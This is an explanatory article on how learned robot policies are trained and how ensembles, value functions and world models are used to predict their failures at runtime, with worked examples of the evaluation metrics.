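# Uncertainty estimation and runtime failure prediction for learned robot policies

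## How a learned robot policy works and what a failure warning must do

Runtime failure prediction means predicting, while a robot is still moving, whether its current attempt at a task will fail. It matters most for robots that run on a learned policy, a neural network that takes in camera images and joint readings and outputs the robot's next movements. Engineers train most such policies on recorded human demonstrations. No set of demonstrations covers every kitchen or warehouse shelf, and in situations the demonstrations don't cover, a policy often produces movements that look just as fluent. For example, a robot that learned to stack small blocks may lose its grip on a larger one and still carry the empty gripper to the target.

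In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) argues that larger datasets will not remove the need for warnings, because homes, offices and shops will always produce situations that lead a deployed policy into error. To produce these warnings, uncertainty estimation assigns a score to each moment of a rollout (one complete attempt at a task), and failure prediction uses the scores to trigger an alarm. It is difficult to distinguish a rollout that is about to fail from one that is merely unusual early enough for a person or a backup controller to step in.

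### Learning from demonstrations

The basic training method is behavior cloning. A person steers the robot through the task while a computer records pairs of observation and action. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used between 90 and 250 of these demonstrations for each of four real-robot tasks. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded observation matches the recorded action. In the simplest version, the loss is the squared distance between the two actions. The loss does not measure whether the robot completes the task or drops a cup, so the trained network has no output for how well an attempt is going.

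Supervised learning normally assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. A moving robot breaks this assumption because each action changes what its camera sees next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes the result, which robotics researchers call compounding error. One mistake leads to observations that the demonstrations never contained, the policy's next prediction is worse, and the errors grow. When they grow gradually, a warning system has a chance to detect the problem before the task fails.

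Zhao, Kumar and colleagues encountered compounding error in tasks such as threading a cable tie and slotting a battery into place (*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, 2023). Their policy predicts a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, in each call. A 500-step rollout takes 500 calls to a policy that predicts single actions, but 50 calls if the robot carries out ten actions from each chunk, so the robot has fewer chances to drift.

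The robot rarely executes the whole chunk. In one test set-up from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, the policy predicts 16 actions, the robot executes the first 8, and the policy then computes a new chunk from a fresh image. The number of steps executed before the policy computes a new chunk, here 8, is the execution horizon. A very short horizon lets the robot switch back and forth between two valid plans, and a very long one makes it slow to react. Chi and colleagues found 8 steps best for most of their tasks.

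The execution horizon also limits how often a detector that uses the policy's outputs gets new evidence. At ten commands a second, the rate Chi and colleagues used on a real robot, 8 steps last 0.8 seconds, and the policy receives no new observations during that time. Successive chunks do overlap, by 8 steps in the T-block set-up, so a detector can compare their predictions for the same future steps.

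### From noise to an action chunk

Most current policies generate a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them. In a diffusion policy, training takes a demonstrated chunk, adds random noise of varying strength, and teaches the network to predict the added noise from the noisy chunk and the observation. At run time the policy starts from pure noise and repeats one update K times:

A ← α · (A − γ · ε(o, A, k) + z)

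A is the chunk being generated, o the observation, ε the network's noise prediction at round k, z a small amount of fresh noise, and α and γ step sizes from a preset schedule. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 rounds and ran the policy with 10, which took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card.

A flow policy learns a velocity instead. Training draws a straight line from a random noise chunk to a demonstrated chunk, and the network learns the direction and speed of travel at points along such lines. To act, the policy starts from noise at s = 0 and moves to s = 1 in small steps of size δ:

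A ← A + δ · v(o, A, s)

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large policies that build on a pretrained vision-language model and follow a text instruction. The field has largely converged on flow generation for these models, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026). SmolVLA, a VLA used in several of the later tests, takes ten flow steps to turn noise into a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each.

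Because the starting noise is random, two calls on the same image can return different chunks. The policy does not return a probability for the chunk it produces. Measuring how widely its possible actions vary requires drawing a batch of chunks, which takes extra computation.

### When scattered actions are harmless

Widely scattered action samples do not always mean that a policy is in trouble. Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle, and half of the demonstrators steered 10 centimetres to the left of it and half 10 centimetres to the right. Having several correct actions like this is called action multimodality. A policy trained to minimise squared error with a single output would learn the average, which leads straight into the obstacle. *Hyper-DP3* (2026), a paper on smaller diffusion policies, lists unsafe behaviour among the results of such averaging. Diffusion policies largely avoid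 this problem. In the T-block task, Chi and colleagues found a state from which the robot could go around the block on either side. Their policy chose left and right about equally often across rollouts and kept to one side within each. The actions sampled in that state therefore point in opposite directions, even though the policy handles it well.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) adapts the usual distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to robots. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation inherent in the task and the demonstrations. When a robot pushes a block close to its corner, the block sometimes slides and sometimes turns, so demonstrators respond differently, and a hundred more demonstrations would show the same variety. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which actions the demonstrations imply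 in a given situation. If the demonstrations include only small cubes and the robot faces one twice the size, they don't determine where the fingers should go, but a few demonstrations with large cubes would.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues write the split as a formula. Let D be the training data and θ the weights of one network among the many that would fit D:

H[p(A | o, D)] = E_θ H[p(A | o, θ)] + I(A; θ | o, D)

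H is entropy, a measure of spread. The left side is the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the entropy of each network's own prediction, averaged over networks, and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder is the disagreement between networks, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks choose between left and right. If each gives left and right a probability of one half, the total is 1 bit, all aleatoric. If one network always goes left and the other always goes right, the total is again 1 bit, but all epistemic. The two cases can't be distinguished from the pooled actions alone.

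Out-of-distribution (OOD) data is data a policy encounters that is unlike its training data. For a robot that folds a rope into a pretzel, Römer, Kobras and colleagues created an OOD case by rotating the rope about its own axis. The rope then bends differently and creeps back after the robot lays it down. The first camera image looks normal, and the difference becomes visible only after one end of the rope is on the table.

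### What the detector has to decide

Agia formally defines a failure detector f that, at time t, receives the rollout so far, meaning all observations up to t and all actions the policy has generated. It returns "ok" or "fail", where "fail" means that the policy would not complete the task if it kept running until the time limit. Römer, Kobras and colleagues use the same definition with the outputs 0 and 1.

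Every detector formally forecasts a rollout's outcome, but its alarm may come before or after the damage. Failure detection flags a rollout that is failing or has already failed, and failure prediction flags it beforehand. The two are easy to tell apart when failure is a distinct event. In a block-sorting task from Römer, Kobras and colleagues, the rollout ends if a block drops off the table outside its box, so an alarm one second later is detection. The pretzel task has no such event. A rollout counts as failed if there is no correct pretzel after 70 policy calls, so an alarm before then is formally a prediction, even if the robot has been stuck since call 20 and an onlooker would already have noticed.

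Some failures need a faster warning than others. Agia wants a fast alarm for erratic motion that could end in a collision, and accepts a slower one for a robot that stalls. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses a stricter deadline, the point of no return, after which the policy can no longer complete the task from its current state. Lead time is the interval from the alarm to that point, or to the failure itself.

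One alarm at any step flags the whole rollout, so false alarms are hard to avoid. If errors were independent, a detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of its checks would flag 53% of successful rollouts with 75 checks each. Many methods therefore set the threshold for the rollout as a whole, often by conformal calibration on held-out successful rollouts.

### How researchers score a detector

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) and most later work count a failed rollout as a positive and a successful one as a negative. For example, if 20 of 100 rollouts fail, a detector might flag 16 of the failures and 8 of the 80 successes.

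- True-positive rate: the share of failed rollouts that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 0.80.
- False-alarm rate: the share of successful rollouts that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 0.10. The true-negative rate is the rest, 0.90.
- Accuracy: the share of all rollouts that it judges correctly, here 88 of 100, or 0.88.
- Balanced accuracy: the mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates, here 0.85.

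Balanced accuracy is useful because failures and successes are seldom equally common. A detector that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 0.80 on these rollouts but a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Some papers also report a weighted accuracy, which weights the two rates according to the ratio of failures to successes in the test set.

Here 16 of 24 alarms, or two in three, are correct, which none of the figures above shows. If only 5 rollouts in 100 failed and both rates stayed the same, the detector would produce about 4 correct alarms and 9 or 10 false ones, and an operator might soon start ignoring them.

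These measures all depend on the alarm threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one. The 100 rollouts form 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and if the failed rollout has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5. AUROC does not measure when the score rose.

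Normalized detection time measures how early a detector raises the alarm. It is the time of the first alarm divided by the maximum length of a rollout, averaged over the failures that the detector caught. If the 16 correct alarms come on average 40% of the way through the maximum length, the normalized detection time is 0.40. Taken alone, this number is as easy to game as accuracy. A detector that waits for the last permitted step can get perfect accuracy by checking whether the task is finished, but its warning comes too late to be useful. Raising the alarm at the first step of every rollout gives a perfect detection time, but it also flags every success as a failure.

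The second case occurred in a comparison by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, which included PCA-kmeans, an existing method that measures how far the features of the current image lie from clusters of familiar ones. On a real robot that pushes a chair under a table, PCA-kmeans had a true-positive rate of 1.00, a true-negative rate of 0.00 and a detection time of 0.00, which means it flagged every rollout at the start. The paper puts a detection time in brackets whenever either rate falls below 0.4.

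They also proposed a combined measure, timestep-wise accuracy. A correct alarm scores 1 minus its normalized detection time, a missed failure scores 0, and a success without an alarm scores 1. The final score is the average of the mean score for failures and the mean score for successes. In the example, the 16 detected failures average 0.60, so the mean over all 20 failures is 16 × 0.60 / 20 = 0.48. The mean for successes is 0.90, which gives a final score of 0.69.

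| Detector, on 20 failures and 80 successes | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Detection time | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Alarm only at the last step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Alarm at the first step, always | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| No alarm, ever | 0.80 | 0.50 | none | 0.50 |

All three useless strategies score exactly 0.50, so a published value of 0.60 is only a small improvement on them. Without the balancing, the detector that waits would score 0.80 and the example detector 0.82. In many tasks, even a faultless detector cannot reach the maximum score. If the first sign of failure appears halfway through, as it may with the rotated rope, the highest possible score is 0.75.

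Papers divide the alarm time by different lengths. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the length of each failed rollout, while Römer, Kobras and colleagues use the maximum for the task. In the sorting task, which allows 75 steps, an alarm at step 30 of a rollout that ends at step 40 scores 0.25 (1 − 30/40) by the first definition and 0.60 (1 − 30/75) by the second. Neither version measures lead time. An alarm at 0.30 of the permitted time looks early, but it is too late if the block fell at 0.20.

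Rollout length can also inflate a detector's measured accuracy, because successful rollouts end when the task is done and failed ones often run to the time limit. Rollouts in the chair task lasted 8 policy calls on average, with a limit of 22, so a simple timer could catch many failures there. Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that summing warning scores over the whole rollout could raise accuracy but made alarms come much later. They concluded that the summed score detected failures mainly by their length.

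### Where a warning signal can come from

Researchers have drawn warnings from four sources. One is an ensemble of policies trained separately on the same or resampled data. The policies should agree where the data determine the right action and can differ where data are missing, so their disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty directly. Using an ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training and running the policy. Keller and colleagues add that separately trained networks often converge to similar functions and can then agree on a wrong action.

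Estimating uncertainty from several action samples of one policy takes less compute, since it needs no second network. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* compares successive action chunks where they overlap in time and treats sharp changes as a sign of erratic behavior. This method has to handle action multimodality, and it cannot measure uncertainty about whether the network learned the right function.

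Warnings can also come from unfamiliar observations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a detector that learns what successful rollouts look like and flags departures from them, because nobody can list every way a task may go wrong. But a policy can also succeed in unfamiliar conditions. In tests by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, a sorting policy succeeded in 89% of 100 ordinary rollouts and in 57% of 300 rollouts with changed block sizes and box positions. From these counts, a novelty detector that flagged every changed rollout and no others would catch 92% of the failures but also flag 66% of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.63. On the T-block task, where the policy failed in 60% of even the ordinary rollouts, the same detector would reach only 0.56.

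The last source is past failures. Given recorded rollouts with known outcomes, engineers can train a small network, called a failure probe, to predict failure from the policy's internal features. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* belongs to this group. Such a predictor learns from examples to tell novelty from failure, a distinction the other approaches have to infer. But collecting those examples requires letting the robot fail, which Römer, Seeliger and colleagues point out can be unsafe and costly on real hardware.

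## 2016 to 2021: disagreement among several policies trained on the same data

Suppose an engineer trains five policies on the same demonstrations, each from different random starting weights. In a situation that many demonstrations cover, training pulls all five outputs towards the recorded actions, so they are nearly the same. Far from any demonstration, the loss does not constrain the outputs, so they depend on the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and usually differ. The spread of the five outputs is called the ensemble disagreement.

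Many researchers increase the differences between members by training each one on a bootstrap sample, a random draw with replacement that is as large as the original dataset. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the recorded pairs. This hardly matters where the data is dense, because similar pairs remain, but where the data is sparse, a member may miss the only relevant examples.

For M members with outputs m_j(o) on observation o, the ensemble mean and variance are

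m̄(o) = (1/M) Σ_j m_j(o)

V(o) = (1/M) Σ_j (m_j(o) − m̄(o))²

If five members output 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the variance is 0.0002, while outputs of −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 give a variance of 0.136. An action has several components, such as movement along each axis, and a common choice is to average the variance over them.

Some policies output a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_j and variance σ_j² instead of a single action. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, use the variance of the pooled distribution, which rearranges to

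V(o) = (1/M) Σ_j σ_j² + (1/M) Σ_j (μ_j − μ̄)²

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty and only the second is disagreement, so a detector that uses the total reacts to both.

In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) checked the basic idea on a wavy curve with eight known points. They compared the spread of ten networks' predictions with the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is less certain farther from the data. The two looked similar by eye.

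### Handing control to an expert

Researchers first used these signals to decide when a robot should hand control to an expert during training. They built on DAgger, the training procedure from the 2010 paper on compounding error. In DAgger, the partly trained policy controls the robot, an expert gives the correct action for each situation it reaches, and engineers retrain the policy on the enlarged dataset. The expert has to label every situation, and the robot may crash while the policy is in control.

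*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) addressed both problems with SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger has no ensemble, but papers on the later ensemble methods used it as a baseline. A small second network reads the activations of the driving policy's last convolutional layer and predicts whether the policy's steering will deviate from the expert's. The deviation counts as unsafe if the squared difference is above 0.0025, or a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. Zhang and Cho chose this threshold so that about a fifth of the initial training examples would be unsafe. When the network predicts "unsafe", the expert drives.

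The SafeDAgger experiments used a car-racing simulator with seven training tracks and three test tracks. The expert was a rule-based program with access to the positions of all the cars. A policy trained only by behavior cloning drove perfectly when the second network could call in the expert, which drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. A version that predicted deviations one second ahead, an early attempt to gain lead time, showed a similar trend. The percentages do not show how many handovers were necessary.

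Deviation from the expert is also an imperfect measure of danger. A robot gripper can stray by a centimetre in open space without harm, but the same error may ruin a grasp. Menda and colleagues argued that any single threshold on deviation is too strict far from danger and too lax close to it. In EnsembleDAgger, the learner acts only if it passes two rules:

- Doubt rule: the variance of the ensemble's actions is at most χ.
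- Discrepancy rule: the squared distance between the ensemble's mean action and the expert's action is at most τ.

The discrepancy rule requires the expert's action, so a robot working alone could use only the doubt rule. The doubt rule is based on the assumption that experts avoid dangerous states, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous.

Menda and colleagues first tested the rules on an inverted pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, so they could plot every state in which each rule let the learner act. The doubt rule let it act near the demonstrated states, and the discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered regions where it agreed with the expert by chance. With fixed thresholds, the doubt rule led to no failures in 30 repetitions of six training rounds, while both discrepancy thresholds led to some. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six action components,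 training with the doubt rule produced a better learner for the same drop in the score that the learner and expert earned together. Using both rules was the most cautious option.

The assumption about experts fails at bottlenecks, states that every demonstration passes through but that leave little room for error. An ensemble can agree there and still fail. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combined ensemble variance, which they call novelty, with a learned estimate of risk. Their ensemble has five small networks trained on bootstrap samples. The risk estimate is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q approximates the probability that the policy will reach the goal after action a in state s. Training moves Q towards the target

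y = 1 if s is a goal state, otherwise γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

Here s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the policy's action there, and γ = 0.9999 is the discount factor. The training data include the robot's own attempts, so Q can learn that a familiar state often leads to failure.

The user sets an intervention budget, for example 1% of time steps. The algorithm sets the novelty and risk thresholds at the 99th percentile of their respective scores in states the robot has already visited. A human takes over when either score exceeds its threshold. The robot regains control only when its proposed action is close to the human's and its risk is below the median.

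In the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Most methods started from 30 demonstrations, but behavior cloning had 45 to make up for receiving no interventions. LazyDAgger is a variant of SafeDAgger with longer interventions. In HG-DAgger, a human watches the robot and decides when to step in.

| Method | Successes without help, of 100 | Successes with help, of 20 |
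|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 24 | not applicable |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 49 | 18 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 |

The full method did best without help, though it needed more human actions during training than the others. With help, novelty alone did better than risk alone, but each row of the table is a separately trained policy, so the differences may not come only from the quality of the warnings.

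The paper reports no false-alarm rate, but one can be roughly estimated from its figures. In the 20 assisted rollouts, ThriftyDAgger called the human an average of 1.35 times per rollout, with a standard deviation of 0.66, so at least 16 of the rollouts must have contained a call. Without help, the same policy failed in 27 of 100 rollouts, or about 5 in 20. The method therefore probably flagged 11 or more rollouts that the robot would have finished alone. The 1% budget applies to time steps, and a rollout has about 106 of them, so it allows about one call per rollout. Some of the calls in those 11 or more rollouts may have been sensible, since the human in HG-DAgger stepped in 1.15 times per rollout.

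The calls for help were still rare enough to be useful to a busy supervisor. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants found 33.0 pairs of cards, compared with 20.9 and 17.7. Hoque and colleagues also trained a surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs using camera images. With ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help. With HG-DAgger, it succeeded in 10 alone and in all 15 with help.

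A robot can also blend two controllers instead of switching between them. Rana and colleagues trained an ensemble by reinforcement learning in simulation and combined its mean action μ_π and variance σ_π² with those of a hand-built controller, μ_ψ and σ_ψ²:

μ = (μ_π σ_ψ² + μ_ψ σ_π²) / (σ_ψ² + σ_π²)

If the ensemble outputs 1 with variance 0.01 and the hand-built controller outputs 0 with variance 0.04, the robot executes a blend of the two, 0.8. If the ensemble's variance rises to 0.36, the robot executes 0.1. On two routes through a cluttered office, a mobile robot using this blend arrived after 135 and 117 seconds. The hand-built controller alone took 274 and 277 seconds, and a learned policy without the blend failed on both routes.

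### An obstacle with two correct sides

EnsembleDAgger assumes that the expert mostly acts in one way in each situation. The obstacle from the previous section, which half of the demonstrators passed on the left and half on the right, violates this assumption. Let −1 stand for left and +1 for right, and suppose that each of five members commits to one side, three to the right and two to the left. The mean is 0.2, and the variance is

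(3 × 0.8² + 2 × 1.2²) / 5 = 0.96

The variance of five steering outputs between −1 and 1 is largest when two policies steer fully to one side of an obstacle and three steer fully to the other. Each of the five plans is good, but averaging them is dangerous because the robot would steer almost straight at the obstacle.

Now suppose instead that each of the five members has a single output and trains on squared error. All five learn the average and output about 0. With bootstrap samples of 100 demonstrations, their variance would be only about 0.01, which is too low to trigger an alarm, so the robot drives into the obstacle. The same variance threshold would flag the five good plans.

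Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) observed a related problem in *Diff-DAgger* with an ensemble of five diffusion policies that push a T-shaped block in simulation. The ensemble was a baseline for their own method, which judges a single diffusion policy by its training loss. In the first test, all demonstrations turned the block counter-clockwise. In the second, half turned it clockwise. Ensemble variance flagged every failed rollout in the first test but also 89% of the successful ones. In the second, it flagged 29% of the failures and 10% of the successes. With ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate added, the ensemble flagged 100% of the failures and 98% of the successes in the first test, and 58% of the failures and 34% of the successes in the second. Balanced accuracy in these four cases was between 0.51 and 0.62, only slightly better than the 0.50 of a detector that never raises an alarm.

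Lee and colleagues suspect that the threshold caused the missed failures. They set it from the variance on the training data, which was already high because the demonstrations contained two plans, so unfamiliar states no longer stood out. Raising the threshold to tolerate harmless variety therefore also makes it harder to detect states with little training data.

### The cost of several policies

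Lee and colleagues measured how much extra computation the five block-pushing policies needed on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. Compared with their single-policy method, the five-member ensemble took 5.1 times as long to train and 3.8 times as long to compute actions. Setting the threshold took 48 times as long, because the whole ensemble had to process the training data. One round of retraining took about 4.2 hours, 7.8 times the single policy's 0.54 hours. The networks in ThriftyDAgger's ring task had only two hidden layers, so five copies took little computation. Ensembles of large flow policies, which researchers also built in 2026, need much more.

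Dropout, a common alternative to an ensemble, randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. If this continues at run time, repeated calls on the same image give different actions, and their spread replaces ensemble disagreement. This saves training time because only one network is trained, but each sample still needs a pass through the network. In the eight-point test by Menda and colleagues, the ensembles resembled the Gaussian process more closely than dropout did. Their plain ensemble needed 300 training epochs per network, while dropout needed 2,400. They caution that their noise-free data could hide some of dropout's benefits.

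Another shortcut is for the members to share a backbone, the large part of the network that processes the image, and have only a small output layer each. The robot then does most of the computation only once. But the members can no longer disagree about anything the backbone discards. If the backbone produces the same features for a small cube and one twice its size, each output layer will produce the same action for both cubes.

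### Ensembles in 2026

Disagreement can also be used to train a policy. Disagreement-regularized imitation learning (DRIL) first trains an ensemble by behavior cloning, then uses the ensemble's variance to set the reward for reinforcement learning. The learner receives +1 when the variance is low and −1 when it is high, which should steer it back towards demonstrated situations.

Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, tested DRIL on a simulated racing car that steers from images. The ensemble always had five Gaussian policies. The learner was either Gaussian, with actions clipped to the valid range, or used a Beta distribution, which produces only valid actions. Let Σ(o) be the covariance matrix of the five predicted actions. The uncertainty of action a is

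u(o, a) = aᵀ Σ(o) a

The reward turns negative when u exceeds the 98th percentile of its values on the expert's data.

With the Beta learner, u often stayed below the threshold even when the car scored badly or left the track, so the reward was almost always +1. The formula may contribute, because smaller actions produce a smaller u, and a car that barely steers or accelerates gets a low u however much the ensemble disagrees. In the setting with 20 demonstrations from a Beta expert, the Beta learner averaged 794 points after behavior cloning and 267 after the full DRIL training. An average above 900 counts as solving the task. The uninformative reward cannot fully explain the decline, since Gaussian learners also got worse after an early peak. Larger ensembles did not prevent the decline. Each configuration had one main training run, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

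In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) returned to using disagreement as a run-time alarm, for a robot arm that handles laboratory glassware. Each ensemble has 5, 10 or 15 recurrent networks, each trained on a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations, and the robot executes the mean of their actions. When disagreement stays high, a slower rule-based controller takes over.

Each action component has its own variance threshold, for example the 90th percentile of the values from successful rollouts. A component counts as uncertain if its variance exceeds the threshold in at least 8 steps of a 9- or 10-step window (about 0.2 seconds), so a brief spike is not enough. The switch happens when more than two components are uncertain.

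The thresholds need no examples of failure, but Jones and colleagues used failed rollouts to choose the count of 8. They chose it for its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and the share of alarms that are correct. F1 was 0.90 for lifting a vial, 0.91 for moving one and 0.87 for inserting one into a rack. These values are probably somewhat optimistic, since they chose the count that gave the best scores. With a count of 1, F1 was 0.67 on every task, the same as for a detector that always raises the alarm when half the rollouts fail.

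Switching to a backup controller raised the success rate of a five-member ensemble from 63.7% to 98.3% at moving vials, and that of a 15-member ensemble from 42.0% to 68.0% at insertion. These gains depend on the backup controller as well as the detector, because even needless switches improve the success rate if the backup is reliable.

In the insertion task, the success rate without switching fell from 55.0% with 10 ensemble members to 42.0% with 15. Jones and colleagues suggest that larger ensembles produce smaller movements, so the robot runs out of time. Averaging members that favour different directions would shrink the movements in this way, as it does at the obstacle. Switching to the backup controller reduced dropped or badly tilted vials in the other tasks but not in this one. Some vials sat slightly askew in the rack while the variance stayed below the threshold, and others toppled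 before the backup controller could prevent it.

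## 2022 to 2024: predicting where the next actions will lead

ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate was an early attempt to predict the outcome of the robot's next actions, which ensemble disagreement does not do. Later methods took this further. All of them need some record of attempts going wrong, either failed rollouts or moments when a person stepped in.

### A value function for opening doors

*Asking for Help* (Gokmen, Ho and Khansari, 2023) studies wheeled robots that open latched doors in more than 50 meeting rooms. The robot has to find the handle, turn it, drive forward and enter the room. It can fail, for example, by holding the handle too close to its pivot or hitting the door frame.

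Their warning signal is a value function, which estimates from the current state how well the attempt will end. People labelled the outcome r of each rollout as 1 for success or −1 for failure, and step j of the rollout received the training target

G(s_j) = γ^Δ_j · r

where γ is a discount factor below 1 and Δ_j is the distance from step j to the end of the rollout. With γ = 0.99 and distance counted in time steps, a state 10 steps before a failure has a target of −0.90, and a state 200 steps before it has −0.13. The value therefore starts near zero and moves up or down as the end approaches.

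Measuring distance by time is a problem when a robot is stuck, because the network must predict different values for nearly identical images. Gokmen and colleagues also tried measuring distance by how much the robot moved and by how many pixels changed. The pixel measure worked slightly better than the other two.

One network produces both the actions and the value from depth images. It learned the actions from about 2,900 demonstrations. It learned the value from those demonstrations and three quarters of about 9,000 supervised rollouts, which more than 100 earlier policies had produced over several months. The robot stops and asks for help when the value stays below a threshold for a set number of frames. A threshold of −0.15 for 20 frames (two seconds) worked best.

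On more than 2,000 remaining rollouts, this detector caught 81% of the failures, and 86% of its alarms were correct. A classifier trained to label every frame with its rollout's outcome caught 74% of the failures, and 73% of its alarms were correct. Cutting the detector's wait to half a second lowered its F1 score only from 0.83 to 0.81. These figures are probably a little optimistic, since the team chose the threshold and the wait on the same rollouts.

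The paper's introduction gives 14% as the share of successful rollouts that triggered a false alarm, but it is the share of alarms that were false. The reported accuracy of 0.89 implies that the detector flagged about 7% of the successes and that about a third of the test rollouts were failures. The paper's policy succeeds 85% of the time. If the detector caught failures and flagged successes at the same rates for that policy, 100 rollouts would produce about 12 correct alarms and 6 false ones, so a third of the calls for help would be unnecessary.

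The tests did not measure lead time. In one illustrated rollout, the value fell below −0.3 just as the robot's elbow was about to hit the door frame, and the robot stopped. The value function also learns from the rollouts of earlier policies, so its predictions are too low if the new policy is better, which causes needless calls, and too high in situations where the new policy is worse.

### Simulating the next ten steps

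A value function compresses the future into one number. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, instead simulate the next few steps with a learned dynamics model, which predicts how the robot's situation will change after an action. At each check:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images and the robot's joint readings into a short vector, the latent state.
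2. The policy proposes an action for this latent state.
3. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the recent ones and the action.
4. The policy and the dynamics model alternate until they have covered ten steps.

The dynamics model samples randomly, so the monitor can repeat the prediction 200 times and average the results. It calls a person if the predicted states are, on average, too far from the nearest states in the demonstrations. Otherwise, a classifier estimates the probability of failure, and the monitor calls a person when this estimate exceeds 0.6 in 5 of the last 10 steps, which filters out brief spikes.

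Training the classifier requires no completed failures. In the first round of deployment, a person watches every rollout and takes over when something looks wrong, and the states just before each takeover become the classifier's failure examples. The states during the takeover form a separate class because they often resemble the states before it. In later rounds the person watches only after an alarm, and every round adds training data for both the policy and the monitor.

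These labels record a person's judgment of danger, which may be wrong. Gokmen and colleagues had found that people who try to stop a robot before it fails often step in too early, because the robot moves in an unfamiliar way, or too late, because the situation worsens quickly. A monitor trained on early takeovers would learn to repeat the supervisor's false alarms. Liu, Dass and colleagues used only one supervisor per task, so their results don't show how much the labels depend on who is supervising.

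They tested the monitor on two simulated tasks and two real ones, with ThriftyDAgger as the main baseline and a similar number of interventions for each method. The table shows the success rate with human help in the third round and how well the alarms matched a supervisor's judgment. The overlap is the number of time steps that both the method and the supervisor marked as failing, divided by the number that either marked.

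| Task | Success, monitor | Success, ThriftyDAgger | Overlap, monitor | Overlap, ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100.0% | 88.1% | 0.279 | 0.153 |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% | 0.255 | 0.197 |

The success rates depend on the policy and the person as well as the monitor. The overlap compares the detectors more directly because each was tested on the same recorded rollouts, though only this monitor had learned from human takeovers. Its best overlap is modest. If the monitor and the supervisor each marked 100 steps, an overlap of 0.317 would mean that both had marked the same 48 steps.

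The paper accounts for human workload by dividing the success rate by 1 + H/T, where H is the number of human interventions and T is the number of time steps. A system with a 95% success rate and H/T = 0.2 scores 0.79, about the same as a robot that succeeds 79% of the time without help. The monitor scored 16% higher than the baselines on average. The score does not distinguish useful calls for help from needless ones.

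Liu, Dass and colleagues also examined why the baselines raised so many false alarms. Ensemble variance rose when the robot grasped or released an object, because the demonstrations varied at those moments. ThriftyDAgger's Q value tended to increase as the robot progressed through the task, so a fixed threshold gave false alarms early and missed failures near the end. The ±1 outcomes in *Asking for Help* probably reduce this problem, because the value of an early state is near zero, above the alarm threshold.

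In the two simulated tasks, using both the novelty check and the failure classifier gave a higher success rate than using either alone. The classifier detected small errors at bottlenecks, where the state looks familiar, and the novelty check detected larger departures from the demonstrations.

### One world model for many tasks

This monitor needs a new dynamics model for each task. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, a system for groups of robots in which many tasks share one visual world model. The model learns to compress camera images into vectors, reconstruct the images from those vectors, and predict the vectors of future images. Training requires only unlabeled video recordings of robots at work, and the model stays fixed during deployment.

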